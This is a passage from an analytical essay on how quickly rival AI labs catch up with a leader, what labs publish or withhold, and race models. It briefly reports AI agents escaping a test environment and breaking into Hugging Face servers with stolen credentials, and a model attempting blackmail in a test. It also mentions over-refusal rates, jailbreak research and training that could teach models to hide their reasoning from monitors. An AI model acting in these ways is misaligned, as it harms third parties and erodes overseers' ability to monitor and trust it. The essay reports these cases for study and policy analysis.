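| Scores above GPT-4's | 81% | over 99% | 100% |
| The same, with GPT-4's own jump | 63% | 89% | 100% |

All four methods give at least an 88% chance that a rival arrives within six months. Their estimates for three months range from just under 50% to 80%.

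These figures are for the fastest rival, and any particular lab would usually take longer. If each of three rivals independently had a 40% chance of arriving within three months, the chance that at least one did would be 78%. The fastest rival has nearly always been one of three companies. Anthropic was the first to match seven of the 17 leading models, Google five and OpenAI four. The remaining model was o1-mini, and DeepSeek's R1 was the first model from another lab to beat it.

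### Where the base rate could mislead

The 17 cases are not independent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first rival to match four of the OpenAI models, all on the same day, and only 12 different models account for all 17 matches. With so few cases, a perfect record doesn't guarantee that the next model will also be matched within a year. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. This gives an estimated 95% chance of a match within a year, based on 17 out of 17 cases, and 84% within six months, based on 15 out of 17.

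Tiny differences in score can also greatly change the measured wait for a rival to catch up. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Counting that as a match would cut the time a rival took to match o3 from 216 days to 84.

Release dates are a more serious problem, because labs choose them. Epoch AI dates o3's publication to December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced its results, but OpenAI did not release the model until April 2025. Another lab took 333 days to beat o3 counting from the announcement, or 216 counting from the release, though the released version may have differed from the one OpenAI first tested. Some models never enter the count. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

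The base rate is also a good guide only if the last step to human-level AI resembles the earlier ones. Since 2023 the labs have mostly advanced by adding compute and refining methods their rivals also had. Reasoning models were the clearest exception, and competitors reproduced them within two to five months, but OpenAI had announced what it had done. If there is a 20% chance that human-level AI needs a discovery much harder to copy, and a rival would then have only a 40% chance of arriving within six months, the estimate falls from the 88% base rate to 78%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a rival can still be likely to arrive within six months despite moderate doubt about the last step.

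### Earlier technology races

Six well-known milestones from the Cold War had very different lags:

| Milestone | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, loosely defined | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
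| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| People on the Moon | United States, July 1969 | Nobody yet | More than 57 years |

The Soviet Union was four years behind on the atomic bomb because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium while recovering from a devastating war. Its first production reactor started up only in 1948, and it tested its first bomb about a year later. Soviet scientists already had the idea. Ord notes in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb* (2022) that teams in many countries knew in advance how much the technology might matter and tried to develop it. Soviet spies also obtained the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied.

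Kokotajlo uses this case to show that a lead can survive spying, which is true when the follower lacks the materials. A Chinese lab that steals a training method but can't get enough chips is in a similar position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have huge data centres, so they could use a stolen or rediscovered method much sooner.

The Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb depends heavily on what counts as one. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 got only a modest part of its energy from fusion, and its design could not be scaled up very far. The Americans had already tested a two-stage design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compressed a separate supply of fusion fuel. Soviet scientists worked out that idea in the spring of 1954, three years after the Americans, and each country then took about 20 months to test it. The Soviet Union had the materials and the expertise,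 so most of the three-year lag was the time it took to find one secret idea. Of the precedents, this is the strongest reason to doubt that a rival would match a secret AI discovery within months.

The United States launched a satellite soon after the Soviet Union did because it was already building its own rockets. But the Soviet Union never followed the United States in landing people on the Moon. Its N1 Moon rocket failed in all four test launches, and the government abandoned the attempt. A follower may therefore stop trying once it has lost, although an AI lab would have strong commercial reasons to continue.

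Today's frontier labs are most like the competitors in the satellite race, since they run parallel programmes with similar equipment. These six milestones help explain why lags differ, but they don't give a reliable average, because they are famous examples rather than a random sample and the competitors were governments that could not hire each other's staff.

### How the answer changes with secrecy and government limits

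The table below gives illustrative chances that the first rival reaches human-level AI within each period after the leader does. These chances are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Case | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs continue to release their best models | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| The leader automates its research in secret | 35% | 60% | 80% |
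| A government limits compute or training | 25% | 40% | 60% |

If labs kept releasing their models publicly, conditions would stay closest to those of the past three years. The chance of a rival arriving within months would then be close to the base rate, but slightly lower because labs may keep some models hidden and the last step to human-level AI may be unlike earlier ones.

A leader that automated its research in secret would leave its rivals much less to copy. Leaks may also matter less when research is faster. Kokotajlo assumed in 2019 that if research ran 10 or 100 times as fast, people would not leak or steal secrets that much more often. If a departing employee's knowledge takes six months to become useful at a rival, a leader working at ten times the old speed makes five years' worth of progress in that time.

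However, rivals would probably be automating their research too, and they would still have their own chips, staff and models even if the leader kept its discoveries secret. As in Gan's model, whether their lag grew or shrank would depend largely on compute. The 60% chance of a rival arriving within six months assumes that at least one rival has nearly as much compute as the leader and that the leader has no secret as hard to discover as the design of the two-stage bomb.

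A rival that arrived within three months might still not be the leader's equal. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI multiplied the supply of top research talent by 1,000 but made progress only 25 times faster, because experiments still needed chips. At that speed, a three-month lag would equal more than six years of progress at the old pace. Outsiders might also think the rival was first if it reached human-level AI four months after the leader and released its model, while the leader announced nothing.

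A government might step in precisely because a lead seemed so valuable. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. What intervention did to the lag would depend on which labs had to obey:

- If a government stopped all its frontier labs from training stronger models once one had reached human level, its rivals would stay behind for as long as the freeze lasted. Foreign labs could continue.
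- If it stopped only the leader, the others could catch up, though they would have fewer new discoveries to copy.
- If it restricted chip exports, foreign labs would fall behind while domestic ones were largely unaffected. The AI Futures Project thought enforcement of the American chip controls could decide whether a slight lead over China in 2027 shrank to almost nothing by 2030, or a strong one lasted until 2035 and beyond.
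- If governments required labs to share their research, the lag could shrink even as overall progress slowed. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose extensive transparency between the United States and China in *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

The low figures in the table assume a freeze that covers most of the leading labs. Milder limits would bring the figures closer to those in the first case.

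Suppose, again for illustration, that the chances are 50% for continued releases, 35% for secret automation and 15% for government limits. The overall chance of a rival arriving would then be about 46% within three months, 70% within six and 85% within a year. Swapping the weights on continued releases and secret automation lowers the six-month figure only to 66%. Keeping the original weights but halving a rival's chance of matching a secretive leader within six months, from 60% to 30%, lowers the figure to 59%. The estimate therefore depends more on how well a leader could keep its discoveries secret than on a moderate change in how likely it is to try.

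## What do the labs share now, and what do they keep back?

Most American frontier labs no longer publish the methods behind their best models, while several Chinese labs still do. A leading lab that wanted to work in secret would therefore already have some of the necessary habits. The American labs also publish a good deal of safety research and occasionally test one another's models, but each decides for itself what outsiders may see.

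### From the transformer to GPT-4

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. They described the network layer by layer, listed their training settings and released their code. Their training data came from public collections of translated sentences, and their larger model took three and a half days to train on eight chips. Many university departments could have repeated the work. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later.

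OpenAI became more secretive in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but held back the full version until November, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. In 2020 it published GPT-3's size, training data mix and training compute, but sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. In March 2023 it withheld GPT-4's weights too, and its technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method.

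OpenAI's stated reasons were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. The report contained one scientific result that rivals could use. OpenAI had used the results of smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, to predict how well GPT-4 would do on unseen code. But OpenAI plotted compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the report showed that the prediction had worked without revealing how much compute GPT-4 had needed.

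Google became more guarded about publishing at about the same time. In January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Hassabis told TIME magazine that DeepMind might have to publish less. He complained that freeloaders, including nation states, were "reading but not contributing to that information base".

The complaint was partly fair. ChatGPT relied on a design that Google had published, and two months later OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4. But OpenAI had contributed too, with a 2022 paper on InstructGPT that explained how to use human feedback to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Google's chatbots later used the same approach.

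In February 2023, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to The Washington Post. DeepMind had tightened its own rules by 2025. That April, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One current researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer papers now.

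Since 2023, another lab has typically taken about three months to match a leading model. Under a six-month embargo, rivals would often have caught up by other means before the paper came out.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the former researchers also said DeepMind had withheld findings that made Google's own models look weaker, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had blocked a paper on flaws in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks such papers, saying it gives the affected company time to fix the flaw before publishing. Both accounts are anonymous. If the employee's is right, DeepMind was protecting its reputation and its relations with a rival, which withholding useful methods would not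 do.

### What a rival can learn from each kind of disclosure

A lab can be open about one thing and secretive about another, and some disclosures help a follower far more than others.

| What the lab discloses | Example | What a rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | OpenAI's announcement of o1 | Move staff and chips to the same goal |
| Raw results | OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | Check the results and judge how strong the model is |
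| Safety evaluations | The system cards that labs publish with new models | Repeat the tests on its own models and look for the same faults |
| A recipe | DeepSeek's paper on R1 | Train its own version, if it has the compute and data |
| Weights | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Run, study and modify the model at once |

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a training recipe, but not the data it used to train the model. The research institute Ai2 goes further with its OLMo models by also publishing the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. OLMo is well behind the frontier, so Ai2 gives away much less of commercial value.

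OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are an extreme case of publishing results without the method behind them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking the proofs by computer, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

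Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On that count, the model solved or advanced about 9% of them. A rival could use this to estimate how strong OpenAI's best internal model was at mathematics, and could conclude that it didn't need elaborate human guidance. But the manuscripts didn't show rivals how to train a model that could write them.

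Labs already keep their recipes secret, so a leader that automated its research in secret could continue to do so. But it would have to stop announcing its best models and their results, which labs now do to win customers, investors and staff.

### Practice in 2026

The labs differ most in whether they release weights:

| Lab | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The gpt-oss models of 2025, but not its main GPT models | Few details since GPT-4 |
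| Anthropic | None | Generally unpublished |
| Google | Gemma models, but not Gemini | Some papers, after review and sometimes a delay |
| Meta | Llama models up to 2025, but not Muse Spark at its launch in 2026 | Detailed for Llama 3, much less since |
| xAI | Older Grok models | Very little |
| DeepSeek | Its main models | Detailed papers |
| Moonshot | Its main Kimi models | A detailed paper on Kimi K2 |
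| Alibaba | Many Qwen models, but not its largest ones in 2025 | Detailed papers on its open models |

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish research that makes AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up capability progress. It also disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released the first public version in March 2023, so a leading lab has already kept a strong model to itself for most of a year. Rivals could not study Claude as a product during that time, although ChatGPT reached the public first.

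Meta has moved away from its earlier policy of openness. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were good for Meta and for the world, and Meta published a long, detailed paper on Llama 3. But in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". xAI releases a model's weights only when the model is well behind its newest one. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, a month after it launched Grok 4.

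The Chinese labs also differ in how much they share. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published weights alongside papers that cover practical problems, such as how Moonshot kept Kimi K2's training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but in 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Baidu, the search company, had long argued for closed models but released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

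The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rough measure of how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers at Stanford and elsewhere who produce the index changed some of the questions and companies between the two years, so part of the drop may come from the method. They found companies especially secretive about training data and compute.

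Laws now require labs to disclose some safety information, but not how they train their models. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they launch a new frontier model. It lets them remove trade secrets from what they publish.

DeepMind may have lost some staff because of its secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Zeki, whose data it used, thought the stricter publication rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. But a quarter of the people who had left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Anthropic publishes little about how it makes its models more capable, so they can't have gone there for the freedom to publish such work.

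### What passes between labs for the sake of safety

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies switched off some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings in August.

The tests gave each company an outside view of its models' weaknesses. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 overall behaved about as well as Claude or better.

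The companies gave each other access to their models and shared the test results, but they did not share weights, training methods or unreleased models. OpenAI normally gives outside developers only a summary of its models' reasoning, which makes it harder for a tester to see why a model misbehaved. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out, so the tests did not cover its newest model.

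The two companies kept this cooperation separate from their commercial rivalry. WIRED reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude at about the same time, after accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Some labs share information more broadly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one member learned of a trick that defeats safety filters, for example, it could warn the others before attackers tried it on them. The Forum did not publish the full agreement, and outsiders can't tell how much its members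 exchange. Neither xAI nor any Chinese lab belonged to the Forum when it made the announcement.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share signs of distillation by Chinese labs. They limited what they shared because they were unsure what competition law would allow. This cooperation was meant to protect their methods from others, so it is poor evidence that they would share those methods with each other.

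Researchers at rival labs also write papers together. In July 2025, staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several research organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and warned that certain kinds of training could make that reasoning more misleading or impossible to follow. Writing this shared position and its recommendations did not require any lab to reveal how it trained its own models.

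*The Attacker Moves Second*, published that October, involved more experimental work. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and against instructions hidden in text the model reads. They broke most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts. All the labs gained from learning that these defences were weak, and none had to reveal its own because the ones tested were already public.

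Labs also release tools that their rivals can use. OpenAI published most of the datasets it uses to test whether a model's reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour, along with code for calculating the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Another lab can run the same tests on its own models without showing anyone the results. OpenAI gives away little, because the tests measure a safety property and don't show how to build a stronger model.

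OpenAI has also disclosed an embarrassing mistake in which it accidentally graded models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. This could teach a model to keep its intentions out of the text that people rely on to monitor it. OpenAI published an analysis of the damage, and outside researchers checked it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was written after discussions with OpenAI staff and mostly agrees with the analysis. A rival could use OpenAI's analysis to check its own training for the same error.

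### The perplexity figures

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed information that rivals had good commercial reasons to want. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how much the company's models had improved in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before it gets further training as an assistant (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki 2026).

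A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its perplexity is

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Researchers often use loss and perplexity interchangeably.

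OpenAI published figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

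Rivals could learn more from these figures than that OpenAI was improving. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Knowing this would help a competitor decide how to use its chips. The figures also included an unreleased model that did better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

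Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought establishing shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that labs agree on limits for perplexity and other metrics, and cross each limit only when they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the disclosure rare for a closed lab. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might result from how OpenAI took the measurements, and OpenAI admitted that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

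Twelve days later, on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer said he was "responding in kind" and published the company's own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher overall capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

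At almost the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many far fewer. This figure may help a follower more than the curve does, because it gives an upper limit on the compute needed for a single run if the follower can match Anthropic's efficiency. But McCandlish did not explain how Anthropic became that efficient, and the figure leaves out failed runs and experiments.

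The two curves don't show which lab is ahead. Each company tested its models on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A direct comparison would need a common text that neither lab had trained on, with loss measured per character instead of per token, since labs divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI is unlikely to give Anthropic its private code, but both could give their models to a trusted outside tester. Even then, the comparison would leave out reinforcement learning. Kaplan objects to a limit on loss partly because labs could respond by doing more reinforcement learning.

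The exchange shows that one lab's openness can quickly prompt another to respond when they share a purpose. Anthropic published its figures just four days after Mowshowitz called on it and Google to do so. But the companies shared only a record of their progress and kept back the data, designs and training methods that had produced it.

### Safety work that stays inside

Labs also keep some safety work to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI for about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that more people there worked on safety than outsiders might expect, but that most of their work went unpublished. He thought the company should do more to publish it. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that the limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable for companies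 and had helped write OpenAI's.

Labs could have innocent reasons for much of this silence. Writing up an internal experiment as a paper takes weeks that a safety team could spend on its next model. Many results are too small or too specific to one company's systems to interest anyone else. Precise instructions for defeating a safety filter could help attackers, and some safety methods also make models more capable. French-Owen's observation is as consistent with these explanations as with deliberate secrecy. The reports that DeepMind withheld unflattering results are more specific evidence of a bad motive, though they come from anonymous sources.

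A company can also hurt itself by publishing bad news. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test, and the headlines were about Claude. The next month Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour in models from all of them. A rival that had found the same behaviour earlier and not published it would have avoided the first headlines.

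Outside evaluators are supposed to make up for some of this, but labs control what those evaluators can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval before they publish. OpenAI says it checks their work for accuracy and confidential information, and that payment never depends on the results. It has given some evaluators access to early versions of models, versions without safety training, and full chains of thought. It has also approved detailed reports by METR, Apollo Research and other groups.

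Excerpts from the contracts show that OpenAI counts any model the public can't use at the time of publication as non-public, and treats everything an evaluator finds by using such a model as confidential. If an evaluator found alarming behaviour in a model that OpenAI then decided to use only internally, the evaluator could not publish the finding unless OpenAI agreed. A secret human-level model would also be non-public, so outside testing under these terms would not by itself alert rivals or the public.

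Anthropic also limits what evaluators disclose. METR saw internal data for its October 2026 study of how fast research at Anthropic was speeding up, but the public version contained redactions. In a forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noted that METR could share almost none of the data behind its graph of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason, since the data covered unreleased models. A month later, Kaplan published a capability trend that included internal models, so some of the secrecy was temporary.

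### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood Research data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything they asked for. These questions don't establish that OpenAI hid anything.

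On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not describe the information or say who had received it.

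The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought.

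The public evidence can't settle who was right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information that the company has forbidden them to share, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who cause it trouble. OpenAI could clarify the dispute by describing the kind of information involved, without revealing the information itself.

The dismissals could discourage sharing no matter which account is correct. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. Much of the cooperation between labs depends on individual researchers judging what they can safely tell someone at another lab. If they don't know what OpenAI allows, they have good reason to ask for written permission first or to say nothing.

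## What does a lab gain or lose by withholding a discovery?

When a lab withholds a discovery that makes models more capable, it usually benefits until its rivals would have found the discovery anyway. The case for withholding a safety discovery is weaker, because a serious accident at a rival would hurt the lab too. Both decisions depend on how quickly rivals could work out the discovery from a product, and on which commitments between labs competition law allows.

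### What secrecy earns

A secret method earns money if it lets a lab sell something its rivals can't, or provide the same thing at a lower cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab spends $10 billion a year on running its models for customers. A new method that cuts that bill by 30% saves the lab $250 million a month. Once its rivals have the method too, competition will push prices down and most of the saving will go to customers. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes the general problem that a company has less reason to pay for research if it can't capture the value of its ideas.

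A discovery can raise a lab's valuation before earning any money, because investors pay for expected profits. The lab can show investors its results without making them public. If secrecy lengthens the lab's lead, the lab has more time for safety work or for pulling further ahead.

Protecting security and preventing misuse are reasons to withhold a discovery even when no money is at stake. Publishing a method gives it to hostile governments and criminals as well as competitors, and some methods could make models much better at designing weapons. Withholding a discovery also lets the lab publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

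### What disclosure earns

Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations with colleagues and future employers. Bostrom thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most talented young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A lab that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to be open. Publishing also lets managers compare their lab's research with work elsewhere.

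A patent gives a lab both credit and legal protection. It lasts 20 years from the filing date and, unlike secrecy, protects against a rival that later makes the same invention independently. In return, the owner has to explain how the invention works. That makes patents a poor choice for most training methods, because a rival could use a patented method in its own data centre without anyone noticing. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019, and its competitors built their models on the design anyway.

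Labs also publish to set standards. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year, so tools that developers built for one company's models could work with the others'. A safety test can spread in the same way, and if it becomes a legal requirement, the lab that designed it will already know how to pass. Regulators may also trust a lab more if outsiders can check its methods.

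The last reason to share is that one company's accident can damage the whole industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share safety lessons. Most of them had regional monopolies, so they gave up little by helping one another. AI labs would give up more because they compete for the same customers.

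### When rivals can work it out anyway

In the cost-saving example, publishing costs the lab $250 million for every month it saves its rivals. If they would otherwise have needed a year to work out the method, the lab loses $3 billion. If the lab is about to launch a product that would let them work it out in three months, it loses at most $750 million. The benefits of publishing for recruiting, credit and influence over standards might be worth more than that.

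A lab that waits to publish can also lose the credit. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, but DeepSeek published a recipe for one, and researchers elsewhere built on DeepSeek's paper. Once a lab releases a product that shows something is possible, it may have only a few months to be the first to explain it.

Some discoveries are much harder to detect from outside than the one behind o1. A customer can see that a model reasons at length, but not how the lab chose its training data or kept a large training run stable. Outsiders may see no sign of a method that speeds up research if the lab only uses it internally. Suppose such a method makes research 1.5 times as fast, and rivals would need 12 months to find it. The lab would gain six months on them. If it released a model after three months that revealed the method, it would gain only six weeks.

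If the unreleased model would have earned $500 million a month, keeping it secret for a year costs the lab $6 billion and adds four and a half months to its lead, or about $1.3 billion for each month gained. A lab might consider that cheap if it expected the first human-level AI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Automated research would also weaken some of the reasons to publish. A lab that can run more copies of a research model has less need to attract young scientists, and it doesn't have to give the copies credit or worry about losing them to a competitor. The commercial pressure to be open would fade just as discoveries became most valuable. Other reasons to publish would remain, because the lab would still need money for chips and could still be harmed by accidents at other labs.

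### A worked choice about a safety technique

Suppose a lab has found a technique that makes accidents less likely and is deciding whether to give it to a rival. On money alone, it should share if

fall in accident probability × cost of an accident to the lab > fall in the lab's chance of winning × value of winning

Let winning be worth 100, and suppose that sharing would cut the lab's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5, perhaps because the rival would spend less time on safety research of its own. The competitive loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If an accident at the rival would cost the lab 500, through new restrictions, lost customers or direct harm, the results are:

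| Fall in the rival's accident risk | Damage avoided | Competitive loss | Net gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 points | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 points | 15 | 10 | 5 |

A fall of three percentage points is plausible if the rival's risk starts high enough. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the leader's normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level by 64%. If sharing a technique helped a rival as much, a 5% risk would fall by 3.2 points. A 3% risk would fall by only 1.9 points, so the lab would keep the technique to itself. Gan assumed this rate of learning, and nobody has measured it.

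The rival might also respond to a safer system by taking more risks elsewhere. If the added risk cancelled half of a three-point improvement, the damage avoided would be 7.5 and sharing would no longer be worthwhile.

When a lab decides whether to share a technique, it leaves out most of the harm an accident would do. Suppose the accident would cause losses of 10,000 worldwide, of which the lab would bear 500, and sharing would put the lab at a competitive disadvantage worth 10. The lab shares only if the technique lowers the risk of an accident by more than two percentage points. Society would benefit from sharing if the risk fell by more than 0.1 points, even counting the lab's competitive loss in full. The lab therefore withholds every technique that lowers the risk by between 0.1 and two points, although the public would be better off if it shared them.

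Making labs pay for their own accidents would not fix this directly, because the lab with the technique still would not pay for its rival's accident. But it would make the rival more willing to buy the technique. In the one-point case, suppose the rival would lose 500 from its own accident and would gain the winning chance that the first lab gives up. The technique is then worth 15 to the rival, and the first lab needs 5 to break even, so both gain at any price in between.

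A secret discovery is hard to sell. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge an idea without learning what it is, and after learning it, the buyer no longer needs to pay.

The competitive loss also depends on how much the lab values a rival's victory. The example treats that victory as worth nothing to the lab. If it were worth 40, the loss from sharing would be 0.1 × 60 = 6, and a fall of 1.2 points would be enough to offset it. Bostrom suggests that labs could reduce conflict by owning shares in one another. Google, for example, has been an investor in Anthropic since 2023.

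### Telling rivals how strong you are

A lab can reveal its strength without revealing its methods, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they published their perplexity and loss curves. Formal models give conflicting results on whether this makes a race safer.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams.

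If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety s depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up and the enmity e between them. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it holds back, the leader's chance of success is worth (1 − e) × s to it. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

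The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

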